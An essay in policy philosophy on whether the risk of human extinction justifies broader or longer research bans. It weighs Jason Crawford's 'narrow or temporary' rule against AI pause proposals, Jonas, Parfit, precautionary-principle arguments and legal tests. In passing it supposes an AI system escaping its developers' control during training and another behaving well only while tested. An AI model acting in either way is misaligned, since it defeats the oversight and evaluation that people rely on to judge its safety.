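# Should the risk of human extinction change how broad or how long a research ban is?

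## The rule that research bans should be narrow or temporary

A research ban is a law, treaty or voluntary agreement to stop some kind of research, usually for fear of an accident or a harmful use of the results. Bans differ in how much research they cover and how long they last. Few people would want to close a whole field permanently over the risk of a limited harm, such as an infection among laboratory staff. But some technologies may carry an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People disagree on whether such a risk justifies a broader or longer ban than any smaller danger would.

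Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, proposed a rule for research bans in *Draft for comment: Towards a philosophy of safety* (2022), an essay he later revised and published. If it ever makes sense to halt research, he wrote, the ban should be "either narrow or temporary". His example of a narrow ban was one on experiments that try to make pathogens more dangerous. For a temporary ban, he cited the pause that genetic engineers observed before the 1975 Asilomar conference, while they worked out safety procedures.

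Crawford argues against the pathogen experiments by weighing their risks against their benefits. The risks are large and obvious, and biology can advance at a fundamental level without the experiments. The balance is rarely so unfavorable for a whole field, because a field contains a great deal of useful work. Crawford also holds that safety is mostly specific to a domain. What protects airline passengers does little against radiation or an engineered microbe, so each field needs its own account of what could go wrong and its own tools and protocols, and a general slowdown provides none of these. In his view, broad progress also guards against dangers that nobody has foreseen, so halting it removes protection. He warns that past a certain point, trying to identify risks by theory alone becomes prophecy, and no one guessed at first that X-rays were harmful.

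Crawford accepts some delays. He counts drug trials as part of pharmaceutical progress, even though they slow the arrival of new medicines. He opens his essay by granting that genetic engineering or AI may threaten the existence of the human race, but the rule contains no exception for them.

### The objection and Crawford's later views

One reader of the published essay agreed with almost all of it but objected to this rule. The reader wrote that the right kind of ban depends on the level of risk, and that insisting on "narrow or temporary" seems insufficient where research seriously threatens human extinction. The reader also guessed that people arrive at the rule by starting out in a group that favours progress uncritically and then looking for a compromise that sounds reasonable. That may be true of some people, but it doesn't affect whether Crawford's reasons for the rule are sound.

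Crawford had already come close to the same thought while the essay was a draft. A commenter recommended the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies become safer through trial and error, and that people who must know an action's outcome before taking it can never act. The reply is unsigned but evidently Crawford's, since the next commenter begins "Agreed, Jason". In it, he accepts most of Wildavsky's argument but makes an exception for existential mistakes, after which "there is literally no way to learn or recover". He adds that the worse the risk, the more analysis and planning people need beforehand, but he does not change his limits on bans.

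His later writing on AI takes the same position. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (2023), Crawford urged people inclined to dismiss the danger to acknowledge the risks and solve them, but "not in order to slow or stop progress". He worried about a regulator that would demand proof of safety before approving anything, and cited nuclear power, where progress had stalled for decades, as a warning. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024), a debate with Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk* magazine, he complained of "generic calls to slow, pause, or halt progress in a field" and said that AI was now attracting them. He supported thorough testing of models before release and monitoring afterwards. He opposed licences for chips, computing clusters or training runs, and any new agency that had to approve systems before release.

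In February 2026, Crawford discussed research by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that failures of powerful AI might look more like industrial accidents than like the relentless pursuit of a wrong goal. He thought the accident scenario was underrated, but he was no less worried than before about AI pursuing a wrong goal, because more coherent systems will be better able to do so.

### What the rule rules out

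A narrow ban covers one type of experiment, and a broad ban covers all or most of a field. A temporary ban, also called a moratorium or pause, has an end date or is expected to end, while a permanent ban is meant to last indefinitely. Crawford's two examples fill the narrow half of the table below, assuming that a ban on making pathogens more dangerous would have no end date.

Current proposals on AI include broad restrictions on research. The AI Futures Project is a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause of research on frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, as Semafor reported. The pause would give the industry time to build safeguards. Senator Bernie Sanders went further in September 2026, announcing legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence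 and a pause on advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary across laws and treaties.

| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The pause on certain genetic engineering experiments before Asilomar | A standing ban on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous |
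| Broad | The pause of frontier AI research in *Plan A* | Sanders's ban on superintelligence |

Because Crawford wrote "or", a ban can be either narrow or temporary and doesn't have to be both. A temporary pause on an entire field passes, and so does a permanent ban on one type of experiment. Only a ban that is both broad and permanent fails. This is more lenient than the rest of his essay, where he writes that safety will not come from banning broad areas of research or from a general slowdown. Read alone, that sentence would also count against *Plan A*.

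Sanders's proposal could be classed as either broad or narrow in the table. It is broad in that it would ban every method of building superintelligence. But it doesn't cover medical software, self-driving cars or most of what people now use AI for, so a supporter could call it a narrow ban on one dangerous product. A ban's scope depends on how finely one divides the field, and there is no agreed way to divide AI.

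### Three ways to read the objection

The reader's comment could mean that a narrow ban is not enough, that a temporary ban is not enough, or that a ban must be both broad and permanent. Each claim needs different evidence.

The complaint may be only that a narrow ban is not enough, because the danger is not confined to one type of experiment. A regulator can list and forbid procedures likely to make a virus spread more easily. But if superintelligence arrives through the ordinary improvement of general models, there may be no equivalent list, and a ban would have to cover the frontier of the field. Someone who holds this view can support *Plan A* and still accept Crawford's rule.

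Whether a temporary ban is enough depends on what happens while it lasts. Some dangers are state risks, which recur every year that a situation lasts, such as the risk of nuclear war while countries hold nuclear weapons. Others are transition risks, which people face once, when they take a particular step, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Delay alone does not reduce a transition risk, so a pause of fixed length helps only if people use it to make the step safer.

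How long a temporary ban should last depends partly on how safe people want to be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that the right choices could make the risks of AI very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied that getting risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He did not believe that researchers were a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system (make it reliably pursue the goals people intend). If a harm is so large that people will accept only a tiny probability of it, and each further reduction in risk takes more research, then the size of the harm lengthens the halt. Lifland wants a halt that is long but temporary. The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred likewise examine strategies for a "long-lasting ban" on developing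 advanced AI, and such a ban need not be permanent.

Only the claim that a ban must be both broad and permanent contradicts Crawford, and it needs stronger premises. Its defender has to show that research throughout the field is dangerous, and that either no future safety procedure could be good enough or nobody could be trusted to judge when one was. The scale of extinction establishes neither point. But it does make wrongly lifting a ban a worse mistake, since no one could reimpose the ban afterwards, so a modest doubt about the judges matters more here than it would for a drug or a pesticide.

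### Bans that last until a goal is reached

Crawford's idea of "temporary" makes his rule even more permissive. He wrote that a temporary ban can make sense "until a particular goal is reached" in working out safety procedures. A conditional ban has no end date and lifts only when a stated finding or event, its exit condition, occurs. The genetic engineers at Asilomar had a goal they could reach within months. But suppose a treaty banned superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that they could build it safely. Agreement might take ten years or a hundred, or it might never come. The treaty would still satisfy the rule as Crawford worded it, because it would have a goal.

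A commenter on *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* suggested a halt of this kind. The commenter argued that safe AI may be possible but very hard, with many traps and no simple way to test whether a method works. In that case people might halt AI progress until they know how to proceed safely, or set up one slow, careful institution and ban anyone who moves faster. The commenter presented this as a pessimist's version of Crawford's approach, and the wording of Crawford's rule allows it.

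Crawford could close the gap by calling a ban temporary only when people can expect to meet its exit condition within a reasonable period. His remarks on nuclear power suggest that he would want to, since he treats a demand for proof of safety as a way of stopping an industry for decades. Two commenters on *Draft for comment* disagreed about the same issue. One said that governments had regulated nuclear engineering heavily without halting it, which slowed both nuclear power and the spread of weapons. The other replied that the United States had halted it in practice, if not in law. But under the tighter definition, whether a ban counted as temporary would depend on a forecast of how fast safety research will go, and Crawford distrusts long-range forecasts of that sort.

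Advocates of strong bans lose little by accepting a conditional one. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless its builders first solve certain problems needs a ban only until those problems are solved, with a strict condition for ending it and a judge who will not waive that condition under commercial or military pressure. Much of the disagreement over "temporary" bans is therefore about who decides that a ban can end, and on what evidence.

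### Probability, size and the point at which harm occurs

In the reader's comment, "level of risk" covers both the probability of a harm and its size. A one-in-ten chance of 10,000 deaths and a one-in-eight-million chance of killing eight billion people both come to 1,000 expected deaths, but they may call for different bans. Crawford's remark that nobody learns from an existential mistake concerns only size, and is equally true at a probability of one in two or one in a billion. If size alone justified a broad and permanent ban, a physicist who could not rule out an extremely unlikely existential catastrophe would have to close the laboratory for ever. The reader wrote of a *serious* threat of extinction, which implies that probability matters too.

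A rule tied to the level of risk is hard to apply because people disagree on whether anyone can estimate that risk. In the exchange between Collier and Crawford, Crawford said that people in the progress movement tend to refuse to put a number on the chance of an AI catastrophe because too much is unknown. Collier also doubts such numbers, but she rejected the idea that the matter is unknowable, pointing out that most of the arguments start from existing technologies and concern the next few years or decades. If Crawford's side is right, no one can tell whether the risk meets a probability threshold for broad bans, but no one has firm grounds for saying that the probability is too low to matter either.

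Crawford's rule is about research, but much of what he favours for AI, such as testing before release, restricts use. He likes how American regulators have handled self-driving cars, where development continues while companies put the vehicles on the road cautiously and in stages. Restricting use works when the harm comes from deployment, but not when it can come earlier, as with a virus that escapes from the laboratory that made it or an AI system that gets out of its developers' control during training. Preventing those harms requires either making the research safer or not doing it.

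### An earlier form of the dispute

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the argument before Crawford did, in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. He proposed "relinquishment," which meant giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. He cited the renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent.

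The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied in essays and in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He thought relinquishing a whole field was unworkable. Nanotechnology, for instance, grows out of a general trend toward smaller devices, which thousands of projects advance for harmless reasons. He argued that stopping them all would mean losing the cures and wealth they might bring, would require something close to a totalitarian state, and would leave the work to the least scrupulous people. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. His example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, which bans only the building of machines that can replicate themselves in the natural environment but sets no end date.

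Kurzweil won this argument without treating extinction as improbable. Joy's article quotes him as giving humanity a better than even chance of surviving, which leaves room for a very large risk, and also cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of extinction is at least 30 per cent. Joy and Kurzweil differed over whether a broad ban could work and what would be lost by imposing one. They could agree on a narrow restriction, as when they jointly criticised the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome in October 2005.

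Collier recalled in her exchange with Crawford that Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, doubted in this period that bans could deal with self-replicating nanotechnology, and suggested that people might have to build advanced AI *sooner* to protect themselves from it. Crawford took this as an example of how hard it is to predict which technology will be more dangerous. Anyone who had set the scope of a permanent ban on the assumption that nanotechnology was more dangerous than AI would have banned nanotechnology research and sped up AI.

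## Ethical arguments that extinction is a special case

Crawford's one concession to existential risk was that nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Others have gone further. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that no one may gamble with humanity's existence, whatever the potential gain. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. The risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors argued that if people keep taking small risks of total ruin, ruin becomes nearly certain. Even if these arguments are sound, they do not show that a ban should be broad or long, because none of them establishes which experiments could cause extinction.

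### Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity

Older moral rules, such as loving one's neighbour, concern people who are alive at the same time. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), Jonas argued that these rules rested on the assumption that humanity would survive, because nothing people did could then threaten its survival. Modern technology can threaten it, so he proposed a new imperative, meant more for public policy than for private conduct: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he turned this into a rule about risk, that no one may stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in a review, *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books).

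Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on Jonas, reconstructs the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a duty to ensure that humanity continues to exist.
2. A statesman may risk a nation's existence in war to avert a terrible evil, but nobody may take such a risk merely to improve on what people already have.
3. People use modern technology to improve on what they have, not to preserve it.
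4. So they may not use it in any way that has any chance of ending humanity.

Jonas admitted that logic alone does not establish the duty in the first premise. Someone can, without contradiction, want a good life now even if it means there will be no people later. He thought the duty needed a basis in metaphysics. Tiarsmith finds Jonas's derivation untenable and argues instead that anyone who thinks a moral principle is binding must also want there to be people who can follow it. This argument works better for principles such as a duty to promote justice, which needs people to carry it out, than for principles such as a rule against lying, which nobody would break if there were no people.

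For research bans, the third premise matters more, and it is often false. Some research, such as work on vaccines or asteroid deflection, aims to preserve humanity. Tiarsmith objects that caution is uncertain too. Removing every risk posed by modern technology would require giving it up altogether, which would leave people unable to survive some natural catastrophes. Where a line of research might prevent extinction as well as cause it, the researcher is in the position of Jonas's statesman, and the rule does not settle whether to ban the research.

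Taken literally, Jonas's rule supports a broader and longer ban, because it makes no allowance for low probabilities and has no end date. Because it protects humanity's "essence" as well as its existence, it could also cover research that would kill nobody, such as genetic changes to human nature, which Jonas discussed at length. But he did not want to abolish modern technology. He recommended a "heuristics of fear", which meant forecasting an innovation's distant effects vividly enough that people would feel the danger and act on it. He also wrote that "ignorance of the ultimate implications becomes itself a reason for responsible restraint". Such restraint should ease as knowledge improves, so this part of his thinking fits a conditional ban better than a permanent one. Jonas also worried that elected governments answer only to people now alive, since "the non-existent has no lobby". If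 he was right, governments will tend to lift a ban too early, and the condition for ending it needs protection from them.

### Parfit's comparison of two wars

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the reverse. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. The survivors of the first war, who would number about 80 million today, could eventually rebuild, whereas the second war would prevent nearly all of civilisation's possible history.

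The conclusion assumes that humanity's future could be vastly longer than its past, and that a small surviving population could still recover that future. It also rests on the moral premise that losing this future would be very bad, even though the people who would have lived in it would never exist. Parfit pointed out that the moral premise does not require counting up happy lives. Someone who cared mainly about science, art or progress towards a just world could accept it, because those projects may have barely begun.

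The philosopher Jan Narveson rejects the moral premise. According to Tiarsmith, Narveson holds that whether humanity continues is a matter of preference, not ethics. If that is right, the second war is worse than the first mainly because it kills the remaining 1 per cent, and extinction is not a special case. Tiarsmith points out an awkward consequence of such views when criticizing the political philosopher John Rawls. If people have duties only to future generations that will actually exist, they wrong their descendants by leaving them a depleted world, but avoid that wrong if they deplete it so badly that they have no descendants.

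Parfit's comparison concerns only the size of the harm. If he is right, people should accept much greater sacrifices for the same reduction in the probability of extinction. That could mean a broader ban, a longer one or neither, depending on what would reduce the probability. The comparison bears more directly on length. A 50-year halt is one twenty-millionth of a billion years, so on Parfit's scale even a long delay loses little, provided that the delayed future still happens. People alive during the halt would still be harmed, for instance if they died of diseases that the research might have cured. The reasoning does not extend to a permanent ban, since permanent stagnation might itself count as an existential catastrophe.

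### No second attempt

Nobody can learn from human extinction after it happens, so precautions have to come beforehand. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, add that a clean record is poor evidence of safety. Anyone who checks the record will find that extinction has not happened yet, even if it is about to.

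The philosopher Stich (1978), in *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, showed how scientists could use experiments to put an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe without causing one. His subject was research that joined DNA from different organisms, which some people feared would produce an epidemic. He wrote that an epidemic would require scientists to create a dangerous bacterium, which would then have to escape, survive in nature and compete successfully with wild microbes. The probability of an epidemic is the product of the probabilities of these four steps. Scientists could test fairly directly how often bacteria escape and whether a weakened laboratory strain can survive outside the lab. Suppose they found a one-in-1,000 chance of escape and a one-in-100 chance that an escaped strain could survive. The chance of an epidemic could then be no higher than one in 100,000, however little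 anyone knew about the other two steps. For those, Stich suggested using the highest estimate that a responsible expert would defend.

Stich's method works only when people know the chain of events that could lead to harm. He conceded that the research might have bad effects nobody had thought of, and that no data would help much in estimating their probability. Taleb and colleagues think this is normal in complex systems, where controlled experiments cannot reveal every effect of releasing something into the world. The method would also fail for an AI system that behaved well only while researchers were testing it, because the test results would not predict its later behaviour.

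The argument from irreversibility is therefore mainly about how a ban should end. Ten years without a disaster would not be enough to lift it. Regulators would need evidence that researchers could gather without running the risk, which may take longer. But much of that evidence comes from research in the field, like the tests of weakened bacteria that Stich had in mind. If a ban is broad enough to stop those tests, regulators may never get the evidence they need to lift it. On this argument, a ban may have to last longer, but regulators have a reason to keep it narrow enough for safety research to continue.

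### The ruin argument

In the theory of gambling and insurance, ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who loses all his money, for example, can't win it back because he has nothing left to bet. Taleb and colleagues apply the idea to humanity and to life on Earth. If people keep taking a small risk of ruin, their chance of surviving every round falls towards zero. With a risk of one in 10,000 each round, it drops below one half after about 6,900 rounds.

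If the annual risk of extinction is a constant *p*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 years and about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. The table compares this with three other cases. Each pause lasts ten years and removes all of the risk during that time.

| Risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
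|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.1% every year after a pause | 91.4% | 37.1% |
| 0.01% every year after a pause that makes the work ten times safer | 99.1% | 90.6% |
| 0.1% once, and none afterwards | 99.9% | 99.9% |

A pause that only postpones a recurring risk achieves almost nothing. To make a lasting difference, people have to end the activity or make it much safer. The ruin argument therefore supports a long ban on an activity that stays dangerous each time someone does it, such as a type of experiment with a virus that might escape. Such a ban could be permanent but narrow, so Crawford's rule would allow it.

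The last row may be the right comparison for a transition risk, because the risk does not accumulate if people are safe after the transition. Taleb and colleagues reply that anyone who accepts a "one-off" risk because it is small has the same reason to accept the next. A society with that policy will face many such risks as it invents new technologies. But their claim that ruin eventually becomes certain holds only if the risks keep coming and do not shrink too fast. If the annual risk started at 0.1 per cent and halved every year, the chance of ever being ruined would be about 0.2 per cent.

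The paper also makes a stronger argument, which does not depend on the risk being repeated. It measures harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. Ruin lasts for ever, so the paper treats the harm as infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. The paper concludes that people must never take a genuine risk of ruin, even once.

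The step to an infinite loss is much weaker than the arithmetic. Parfit's future is enormously long but finite, and a finite loss can be outweighed if its probability is low enough. If the loss were infinite, the size of the probability would no longer matter. Taleb and colleagues soften this by treating some risks as practically zero. These include the risks from ordinary variation in nature, because life has survived trillions of variations over three billion years, but a new technology has no such record.

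They offer a usable test for the scope of precautions, which is whether the harm could spread without limit. They leave local dangers, even severe ones, to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They therefore accept small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from an accident is mostly local, but want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and spread irreversibly. The crops are a doubtful example, because although the paper describes how they might damage ecosystems and food supplies around the world, it is much harder to see how they would cause human extinction. A rule based on what could spread may cover a lot of research whose worst plausible outcome is much less than ruin.

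The paper is also relevant to the progress movement's reluctance to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe when so much is unknown. Taleb and colleagues argue that more uncertainty calls for more caution. Greater uncertainty makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, and people who have been ruined cannot enjoy the good ones.

### Risky research and risky bans

All these arguments are related to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before there is proof it will occur. Under the mild version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Taleb and colleagues go much further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky action.

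During the dispute over recombinant DNA, some people argued for a total ban because nobody could rule out a catastrophe. Stich quotes a trade union spokesman, Anthony Mazzocchi, who said that if a disaster had even the smallest possibility of occurring, "we must assume it will occur". Stich called this the doomsday scenario argument and considered it sophistry. It assumes that people should ban anything that might lead to catastrophe. That would prohibit almost all scientific research, because even the next compound a chemist makes might cause cancer and be impossible to contain.

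Stich also compared the argument to Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of hell is reason enough to become a Christian. The wager fails because there might instead be a jealous god who damns only Christians. Stopping the research might likewise lead to disaster. For example, the climate might change so that people could avoid famine only by quickly altering their crops, which they would not know how to do without the research. So a principle strict enough to forbid the research because it might lead to disaster would also forbid the ban.

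One way to break the tie is to say that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so deaths caused by research count for more than deaths it would have prevented. Stich accepts this for many decisions but not for research bans, because harm is judged against what would normally have happened. If research would normally continue, a ban harms the patients it would have cured, but they are no worse off if research would not normally take place. He sees no obvious way to decide which of these is normal.

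The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that most decisions carry risks whichever option people choose, so a strong version of the principle forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between. But he kept a narrower version for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In those cases, he argued, people should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, while considering what they would give up by taking the precaution. This rule favours a ban if the worst the ban could do is delay some cures, but it gives no clear answer if the ban could also end in extinction.

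In a 2006 article, Sunstein developed a separate principle for irreversible harms. He wrote that when people expect to learn more, it can be worth giving something up to keep their options open, much as an investor pays for the right to decide later. A halt to research can keep options open in this way. Society loses something each year the halt continues, but it can lift the halt later, whereas extinction is irreversible. The case for a halt weakens once it stops producing useful information, so this argument supports a long temporary ban, not a permanent one.

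Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, defends a precautionary principle for threats of catastrophe, in which many millions of people could suffer severe harm. The principle doesn't require a precise probability. A precaution is appropriate only if it creates no further threat of catastrophe, and she has used this condition to argue against schemes for cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. The same condition would apply to a research ban. Because severe harm to many millions is enough to trigger the principle, it does not treat extinction as a separate category.

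The philosopher Daniel Steel gives the fullest answer to the charge of paralysis in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Steel thinks that any usable version of the principle must state how much evidence of danger it requires, how bad the harm must be and what precaution should follow. The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the less costly of the consistent precautions.

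If a government applies the principle to any conceivable route to extinction, it cannot consistently use it to justify a ban on genetic research, because Stich's famine is also conceivable. If the government instead requires a plausible mechanism supported by scientific evidence, the principle can justify a ban when there is such a mechanism by which the research could cause extinction and no equally well supported one by which the ban could. This version does not forbid everything, but people have to argue about the evidence for particular dangers, which is where Crawford and his critics disagree about AI.

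Steel's conditions limit both how broad and how long a ban can be. A broad ban fails the efficiency condition if a narrower, cheaper one would work as well. A very long ban is harder to defend as consistent than a short one, because each extra year is another in which people might face a pandemic or an asteroid without the knowledge that the banned research would have produced. The ruin arithmetic applies to those dangers too.

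### The least restrictive means

Lawyers reach a similar limit by starting from the freedom of research. In American constitutional law, a restriction on free speech must serve a compelling state interest by the least restrictive means possible, according to Middle Tennessee State University's guide to the First Amendment. When the US Office of Technology Assessment examined genetic research in 1981, courts had not decided whether the same protection covers experiments. *Constitutional Constraints on Regulation*, an appendix to the office's report, predicted that courts would probably ask whether the government had compelling reasons and whether "less drastic means" would achieve the same end. It added that limits on research should, where possible, be "regulatory rather than prohibitory, temporary rather than permanent".

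Crawford's preference for temporary bans has a precedent, but the appendix preferred them only "where possible". A temporary ban that cannot remove the danger is not an adequate alternative to a permanent one. Protecting health was the clearest example of a good reason to restrict research, while a belief that there are things humanity should not know was not a sufficient reason.

International human rights law has a comparable test. *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020), from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, accepts limits on the right to take part in science. If several measures could reasonably achieve a legitimate aim, a state must choose the one that least restricts people's rights, and the measure's burden must not outweigh its benefit. States must strictly justify limits on the content of research. Measures that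 set science back should stay in force only as long as they are necessary, which suggests regular review but sets no maximum length.

People have to decide whether a danger is serious enough to justify any restriction before they choose which one to use. The philosopher Carl Cohen addressed this question in "When May Research Be Stopped?", published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1977. According to Stich, Cohen defends a limited protection for free inquiry. Because freedom matters in itself, research should continue if a ban would do only slightly more good than harm, but not if the ban would do enormously more good than harm. A substantial probability of extinction would easily meet Cohen's threshold, but a remote one might not.

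Together, Cohen's threshold and the least restrictive means test allow a heavier restriction when the harm is greater, but never a wider one than the danger requires. If one type of experiment could end humanity and the rest of its field could not, a ban on the whole field fails the test. *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* examines the still narrower approach of looking for safer experiments to replace those that make pathogens more dangerous. Supporters usually justify the dangerous work by its use in developing vaccines or tracking disease. If a safer experiment would serve the same purpose, little is lost by forbidding the dangerous one.

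The size of the harm still affects how broad a ban should be, because people can tolerate less remaining risk when the harm is greater. Suppose a narrow ban would cut the probability of a harm from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and a broad ban would cut it to 0.1 per cent. The narrow ban is good enough if the harm is an infection in one laboratory, and the broad one is excessive. If the harm is extinction, 1 per cent is far too high, so the narrow ban is inadequate. This is the best ethical argument for broadening a ban because of the risk of extinction, but it works only if the broader ban removes more of that risk.

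The legal tests and the strong precautionary principle differ on who bears the burden of proof. *Constitutional Constraints on Regulation* puts it on the government, while Taleb and colleagues put it on the people who want to proceed. The difference may not matter when evidence is plentiful, but it decides the outcome when nobody can show whether a technology is safe or dangerous.

American courts might not apply the stricter test to AI. *Constitutional Constraints on Regulation* distinguishes research from commercial applications, which Congress may regulate if the law has a rational connection to a valid purpose. Training a model in order to sell it arguably counts as commercial. The government may also decline to fund research, although that would do little to slow companies that fund their own. *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science* (2009) suggests that elected representatives,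 not judges, should decide on restrictions that mainly concern the general welfare rather than fundamental individual rights.

### Whether AI is different in kind

Some opponents of a long AI ban accept that AI may be more dangerous than physics or biology but deny that it is dangerous in a different way. They regard AI as a fairly normal science whose risks people can reduce by studying how models work, testing them and setting conditions for their release, and they think calls for a complete ban distract from those measures. Critics reply that no earlier science set out to build something more capable than its makers, and that showing disaster is not inevitable does not show it is unlikely.

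The ethical arguments for treating extinction as special do not depend on who is right about this. They concern a kind of harm, and Parfit's comparison applies equally whether a war, a virus or a computer program causes it. The least restrictive means test does not require AI to differ in kind from other sciences either. If AI is an ordinary science with a much larger worst case, the larger worst case alone could justify heavier restrictions on it.

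The view that AI is a normal science is more convincing as a claim about which restrictions would work. If AI developers can find and correct faults as engineers in other fields do, testing and release conditions may be enough, and a broad ban would go further than the danger requires. But people who hold this view concede that AI has no real equivalent of uranium or smallpox samples, which governments can lock away, so physical controls are less effective. They also point out that training the most capable models takes so much computing power that only a few companies do it. While that remains true, governments could control those companies and leave the rest of the field alone. If small groups learned to build equally capable systems, this narrower measure would stop working, and the danger could then justify a wider one.

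## Whether a permanent ban could itself be a catastrophe

If extinction is so bad because it destroys humanity's future, then a ban that gave up most of that future would also be very bad, even if it killed nobody. Opponents of permanent bans use this argument to claim that the stakes of a ban can be as high as those of extinction. They add that a long ban might leave people without defences against other dangers, or require a government too powerful to remove. Some of these objections apply only to permanent bans, and others apply to bans that cover too much.

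### Permanent stagnation

In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the idea of an existential catastrophe beyond extinction. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) summarises his categories. One of them, permanent stagnation, means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest achievable level of economic productivity and control over nature. A civilisation could stagnate if it collapsed and never recovered, if it collapsed repeatedly, or if its technology levelled off.

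Cremer and Kemp point out that if people lived fairly and sustainably for the next billion years without major technological progress, Bostrom would still put that outcome in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They suspect that few people would agree with him.

Bostrom (2019) argued in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" that stopping technological development completely would mean ending almost all inventive activity everywhere. He thought this "hardly realistic", and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he also wrote that it can make sense to give up particularly dangerous lines of research. His example was laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make material for nuclear bombs easier to produce. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would not justify that risk. His objection to giving up technology in general therefore does not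 apply to a permanent ban on one dangerous technique.

The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice* (2020). He warns of "desired dystopias", bad futures that people choose because an ideology or manipulation has corrupted their judgement. One of his examples, quoted by Cremer and Kemp, is a world that decides to "completely renounce further technological progress", which would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody has shown that this destruction would be certain. People might protect themselves with existing technology, or develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without developing every dangerous invention.

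Ord's claim is plausible only over very long periods. Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess that the natural risk of extinction is between zero and 0.05 per cent per century. Even at the top of that range, humanity would have an even chance of surviving for about 139,000 years. A century-long ban would expose people to at most a 0.05 per cent chance of natural extinction, much of which they would have faced without the ban.

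A permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to classify than a ban on all technology. Most research could continue, but people might never reach the highest feasible level of productivity without machines more capable than themselves. On a literal reading of Bostrom's definition, that would be stagnation. Yet human scientists with narrower AI tools might still cure most diseases and settle other planets, though more slowly. Cremer and Kemp object that the standard definitions don't specify how much of humanity's potential must be lost for the loss to count as existential. Without such a threshold, the argument doesn't establish whether this ban would be a catastrophe.

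The claim that a permanent ban could be a catastrophe depends more on moral assumptions than the case against extinction does. *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus* distinguishes extinction risks, which most ethical views would treat as a priority, from "stagnation risks", whose importance is more open to dispute. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks extinction is wrong because of the suffering it could cause, not because it prevents future people from being born. On her view, a comfortable but technologically static world would not be a comparable disaster. But for anyone who relies on Parfit's argument to justify a very long halt, the premise that makes extinction exceptionally bad also makes permanent stagnation very bad.

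Supporters of a long halt can best reply by distinguishing delay from stagnation. Ord notes that entire galaxies move beyond humanity's reach every year, but the annual loss is only about one part in five billion of what people could eventually reach. At that rate, a 1,000-year delay would lose one part in five million. In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom similarly calculated that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years.

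These figures leave out the harm to people alive during the delay, whom Bostrom's calculation treats as replaceable by people born later. The calculation also assumes that twice as many settled galaxies would be twice as good, and that a civilisation that waited millions of years would turn out as well as one that didn't wait. Someone who gives special weight to people now alive would accept only a much shorter halt. But even that person would be objecting to the length of the delay, and the stagnation argument itself counts only against a permanent ban.

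### How a temporary pause could become permanent

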